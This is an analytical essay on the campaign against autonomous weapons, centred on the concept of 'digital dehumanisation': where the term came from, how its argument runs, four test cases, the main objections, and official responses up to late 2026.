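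An Ipsos survey in January 2017 had found 56% opposed, 24% not opposed and 19% unsure. The Campaign's report does not say who commissioned it. Amnesty presented the later five-point rise as growing opposition, but the 2017 survey covered 23 countries, and the three added in the later survey could account for some of the rise.

Amnesty wrote that people opposed the "development" of the weapons, but the Campaign wrote that they opposed the weapons' "use", and someone could oppose using the weapons while accepting their development. The survey had at most 1,000 respondents per country, so the 52% opposed in the United States is too close to half to establish a majority. Opposition was much higher in Turkey (78%), South Korea (74%) and Hungary (74%).

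Of the opponents, 66% were concerned that the weapons would cross a moral line and 54% that they would be unaccountable. Goose had predicted in 2013 that the moral objection would "carry the day".

The most recent appeal, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), came on 12 November 2026, four days before the CCW's Review Conference. It warned that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". In August, the Campaign's *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) had asked states to approve negotiations at the conference.

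Amnesty took part in some form in the 2026 appeal for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it is unconfirmed that Amnesty and Human Rights Watch issued it together. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026) attributes the appeal to "a coalition of human rights groups" and quotes an Amnesty programme director, who said that autonomous weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat". The German title of Human Rights Watch's release, *Menschenrechtsorganisationen fordern weltweites Abkommen zum Umgang mit autonomen Waffen* (2026), also refers to human rights organisations in the plural. Both details fit a joint statement, but they equally fit separate statements timed for the same day, and the release's English title names no other organisation.

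## Digital dehumanisation

"Digital dehumanisation" is the Campaign's term for reducing people to data and using that data to make decisions or take actions that harm them. The fullest account is Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), by Catherine Connolly, who managed the Campaign's research on automated decisions. She wrote that the process "deprives people of dignity" and removes human involvement or responsibility. Her examples include unfair exam grades, refused loans, wrongly denied benefits, wrongful arrests and autonomous weapons, which she placed at the severe end of the range because they can injure or kill.

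A decision counts as digital dehumanisation only if it does harm. Connolly accepted that turning information about people into data "is not always problematic", so software that spots a tumour in a scan doesn't qualify, even though it treats the patient as a set of measurements. Soka Gakkai International (SGI, 2023), a Buddhist organisation that works with the Campaign, gave a looser definition that covers decisions that "affect our lives", which would include the tumour scan and most of modern administration.

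### Bias, privacy and control

Bias is a separate problem from digital dehumanisation. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) cites a study of three commercial AI systems that guessed people's gender from their faces. Their error rates never exceeded 0.8% for light-skinned men, but for darker-skinned women they were above 20% in one system and above 34% in the other two. Even if engineers closed that gap, a weapon that used the software and treated everyone equally would still attack people because their data matched a profile. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on social robots, draws the same distinction, locating the harm in "the reductive form of representation rather than in its correctness".

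The Campaign has often conflated bias with digital dehumanisation. In a leaflet, Stop Killer Robots (2021) warned that biased systems would advance "digital dehumanisation", as if the bias were the cause.

Digital dehumanisation is a separate problem from invasion of privacy, which concerns how someone gets the data. A landmine reduces a person to a weight without collecting any personal information, and a camera network can invade people's privacy even if no one acts on the pictures. Human Rights Watch argues, however, that developing and training AI weapons would probably require mass surveillance.

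Loss of human control is the concern that overlaps most with digital dehumanisation, because Connolly made it part of her definition of the term. But a weapon can involve one without the other. A weapon that hunts tanks without human supervision is out of control but doesn't target people. If a weapon shoots people inside a small, closely watched area, it may be under control and still reduce them to data. The Campaign's proposed treaty therefore prohibits each separately.

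### Where the term came from

The idea of digital dehumanisation predates the term. In 2013, Heyns told the UN Human Rights Council that delegating decisions to kill "dehumanizes armed conflict even further", and Heyns (2017) described weapons reducing their targets to "the 0's and 1's of the digital code". Moyes set out the whole idea, without yet using the term, in Article 36's August 2019 paper *Target profiles*, which described people being "reduced to certain data points" before a weapon kills them.

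The Campaign's earliest datable use of the term is from December 2020, when its review of the year, *Adapting in the 2020 pandemic* (Stop Killer Robots, 2020), ended by asking readers to help "counter digital dehumanization" without explaining what that is. Early the next year, the Campaign's outreach manager explained it in *Digital Dehumanisation* (Jones, 2021). She wrote that killer robots would process people rather than see them, and that states should therefore prohibit all systems that use sensors to target people.

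Laura Nolan may instead have introduced the term, in *No Dehumanising Tech*. Nolan, a programmer, resigned from Google over Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and then joined ICRAC. Her essay is undated, but it mentions the pandemic and was online by 10 June 2021, when the Campaign held a panel on the subject at a digital rights conference. According to Stop Killer Robots' *RightsCon* (2021), the panel opened with the meaning of the term as Nolan had outlined it. This shows that she shaped the definition, but she may not have coined the phrase.

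Other accounts don't settle where the name came from. Human Rights Watch (2023) credits it to unidentified "experts". Awais and Surana, in *Identity 2.0 on Digital Dehumanisation*, refer to the Campaign's decision to "adopt" the concept, which hints that it came from outside the Campaign, but they are artists commenting on a decision they didn't make.

There is no good reason to credit Amnesty with the term "digital dehumanisation". Amnesty's earliest datable use of it is Coyle's statement of 2 November 2021 that autonomous weapons would "intensify the digital dehumanisation of society" (Amnesty International, 2021), eleven months after the Campaign's review. Nobody from Amnesty was listed as a speaker for the June panel.

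The Campaign made the term the theme of a publicity drive on 7 December 2022, with Connolly's paper and a planned series of six videos. Hayley Ramsay-Jones of SGI presented them. She had already written about racial bias and killer robots for the Campaign, in *Intersectionality and Racism* (2021).

### What Amnesty contributed

Amnesty contributed research to the campaign on technology that governments already use. Connolly wrote that an algorithm could wrongly flag someone for benefit fraud, citing sources that included *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty's 2021 report on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

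Amnesty's other main subject was facial recognition. In January 2021 it launched Ban the Scan, a campaign against the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance, beginning in New York. Ban the Scan concerned policing rather than weapons, but Mahmoudi, who researches AI and human rights at Amnesty, connected the two for the Campaign's audience. Stop Killer Robots' *Emerging tech and AI* features his talk "Killer robots, human rights and digital dehumanisation", and its *Digital Dehumanisation* has an interview in which he and Ramsay-Jones discuss privacy, dehumanising technology and the need to "#BanTheScan". The interview is from the later video series, so it helped spread an idea the Campaign already had.

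On 2 November 2021, Amnesty and the Campaign released Escape the Scan, an augmented-reality filter for Instagram and Facebook aimed at people who were unlikely to read a policy paper. It laid computer graphics over the camera's picture to imitate facial recognition, movement sensors and a weapon's ability to attack "targets" without meaningful human control. For two weeks, shoppers at Westfield Stratford City in London could also try a larger version. Coyle said the filter should show people what killer robots "could soon be capable of". A petition for treaty negotiations accompanied the filter.

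A filter helps explain how a machine might process someone, because users can watch it happen to them. But facial recognition was a slightly misleading choice. It usually identifies a particular person, whereas many of the weapons that worry the Campaign would detect a type of target, such as anything with the heat or shape of a human body. A filter also can't show why dying this way would be worse than dying in an ordinary air strike, and the argument depends on that.

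### From sensor to prohibition

The argument has five steps:

1. A sensor represents a person as data.
2. The weapon uses force when the data match its target profile, the set of conditions under which it attacks.
3. No human considers that particular person before the weapon fires.
4. Killing someone in this way violates their dignity.
5. States should therefore prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

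An armed robot guarding a fence could shoot a woman who walks up to it because its heat sensor registers a warm shape that matches its profile of a human body. The soldier who switched the robot on that morning would never have known she was there. In Moyes's description, such a weapon "simply attacks the source of certain patterns of sensor data".

The dispute is more about dignity than about how the machine works. Dignity is the idea that every person has a worth of their own and is not just an object for other people to use. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) describes a legal test called the "object formula", which forbids treating people as mere objects in pursuit of someone else's goals. It adds that nobody had yet worked out how to apply dignity when assessing the risks of AI.

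The philosopher Asaro argues that humans can appreciate the value of a life because they have experienced loss and will die themselves. Heyns wanted a human to take each decision to use lethal force and bear moral responsibility for each death. He was cautious about how much this would achieve and objected to losing a moment of deliberation only "in those cases where it may be feasible".

Human Rights Watch's 2025 report, written with the Harvard clinic, draws on both of them. It argues that autonomous weapons would violate dignity because they can't value human life, have no compassion, and reduce people to data. The last objection is mainly about timing. Developers decide in advance which data will represent a human target, when no particular life is at stake, and nobody reconsiders that choice when the weapon attacks.

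The report uses the phrase "digital dehumanization" sparingly, as something a treaty should prevent. It examines dignity as one of six obligations and principles, alongside life, peaceful assembly, non-discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. This separates the arguments more clearly than much of the Campaign's publicity does, so a reader can reject the claim about dignity and still accept the one about bias.

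The argument has a gap between its fourth and fifth steps. A weapon that targets tanks may kill the crew without anyone having considered them, yet the Campaign would regulate that weapon rather than ban it. Moyes answers that he objects to using people as the target profile, not to every weapon that harms people. This distinction does less to address the concern about the tank crew, but it makes a workable legal rule. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), by Maya Brehm, lists precedents for such a rule, including the bans on exploding bullets, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines.

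### Four test cases

| Case | Do the data represent a person? | Does a match trigger force? | Does a human consider the person? | Would a ban on targeting people apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence gun | No, a missile | Yes | No person is targeted | No |
| Anti-personnel mine | Yes, as a weight | Yes | No | By the same logic, yes |
| Strike approved by a human from a machine-made list | Yes | No | Perhaps | No |
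| Facial recognition checkpoint | Yes, as a face | Not unless it is armed | Perhaps | Not unless it is armed |

A missile-defence gun such as the American Phalanx is an easy case because it is not meant to target people. It could shoot down a crewed aircraft by mistake, but that would be a failure of control.

A typical anti-personnel mine explodes when something heavier than 10 kilograms presses on its spring, whether that is a soldier, a child or an animal. The mine therefore fits the argument's description of a dehumanising weapon without containing a computer, which suggests that the argument doesn't depend on the weapon being digital. The comparison helps the Campaign, since most states have already banned these mines. But they did so mainly because the mines kept killing and maiming civilians long after wars had ended, not to protect soldiers' dignity.

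Target lists generated by software are the hardest case. On its web page about digital dehumanisation, the Campaign promotes a project about Lavender, software that the Israeli army reportedly used to identify suspected fighters in Gaza. Human Rights Watch says tools of this kind are not autonomous weapons, because a human intervenes before the attack. But someone who approves a name after a few seconds has hardly considered the person. Nolan gives a civilian example, a risk assessment tool that the American immigration authorities changed in 2017 so that it always recommended detention. Officers could override it, but few did, and detentions rose sharply. The Campaign's definition of digital dehumanisation covers such systems, but its proposed ban would not.

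At a checkpoint, software measures facial features, such as the distance between a traveller's eyes, and compares them with a watchlist. If a match only alerts an officer, who then talks to the traveller, a human still has a chance to notice a mistake. If a match keeps the gate shut and nobody can overrule the software, this is digital dehumanisation without a weapon. If a match fires a gun, the system is an autonomous weapon that targets people.

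### Objections

Artillery crews rarely see the people they kill, so they don't consider them individually either. Moyes replies that a commander chooses where and when a shell will land, whereas a sensor-based weapon detects a kind of target and the commander doesn't know exactly where or when it will strike. This is a real difference in control, but it doesn't show that shelling respects the dignity of the people being shelled.

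The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that people invoke dignity too freely against autonomous weapons, and that the victims of a conventional bombardment are no better off. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey concluded that autonomous weapons may offend dignity in several ways but are not unique in doing so, and that critics should not rely on dignity alone. Human Rights Watch quotes Sharkey on why robots can't feel empathy, but her doubts about the dignity argument deserve as much attention.

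Human soldiers also dehumanise their enemies, and have committed massacres at close range. Human Rights Watch concedes that people violate rights, "sometimes egregiously", but replies that they can also show restraint and face punishment. Brehm adds that a soldier may choose not to attack a lawful target. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article comparing autonomous weapons with earlier systematic killing, argues that these weapons weaken their users' moral agency and encourage them to devalue the people they target. Nolan makes a related point using the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's argument, from his work on the Holocaust, that bureaucratic distance lets people do harm without judging it. If they are right, autonomous weapons make human dehumanisation worse instead of replacing it. This claim is about human behaviour, so it needs evidence from people who use such systems.

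The most important objection to prohibitions is that machines might kill fewer civilians. Article 36's *War criminality* (2022) quotes a summary of the roboticist Ron Arkin's view that machines could be programmed never to break the laws of war, and would not feel fear, anger or a desire for revenge. Article 36 rejects this as a reason to abandon prohibitions. Brehm regarded such promises as imaginary "techno-fixes", because applying the law requires judgement about circumstances as well as calculation.

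Both replies depend on doubts that the machine will work. Human Rights Watch also argues that even a weapon that made no errors would violate dignity. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) goes further and recommends putting dignity, rather than the risk to civilians, at the centre of the case against these weapons. Better technology can't refute this argument, but the argument has to hold even when following it leads to more deaths. Suppose soldiers would kill twenty civilians in a battle and machines would kill five. Banning the machines would then lead to fifteen more deaths, and those fifteen people had dignity too. The Campaign can reply that making war easier might kill more people overall, but that is a prediction about consequences, not an argument from dignity.

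A term that covers both exam grades and killing may be too broad for a weapons treaty. Human Rights Watch has said the idea could apply to self-driving cars and medical diagnoses. A government willing to ban autonomous weapons might hesitate if accepting the principle seemed to mean condemning its own welfare software. Awais and Surana defend the breadth as a "spectrum of harm" that can bring campaigners on surveillance or workers' rights into the coalition. That makes sense for recruitment, and the Campaign avoids most of the problem in drafting a treaty by proposing a narrower rule against systems that target people. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* links this rule to the broader idea by calling digital dehumanisation "inherent" in such systems.

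### Official language

It is unclear whether any government or UN body has adopted the phrase "digital dehumanisation" in a formal text, but several have expressed similar concerns. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, objected in 2019 to autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment". *UN Secretary General says 'Killer Robots' must be stopped* (Hale, 2026) reports that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, called the weapons "morally repugnant" in July 2026.

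Others have also supported the narrower rule without using the Campaign's vocabulary. According to Brehm, a German army position paper of October 2019, more than a year before the Campaign's 2020 review, raised particular concerns about autonomous weapons intended mainly for use against people. The ICRC blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026) called on states to revisit a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Because the CCW's experts cut ethics from their text, supporters of such a ban will have to reintroduce the ethical argument when the talks resume.
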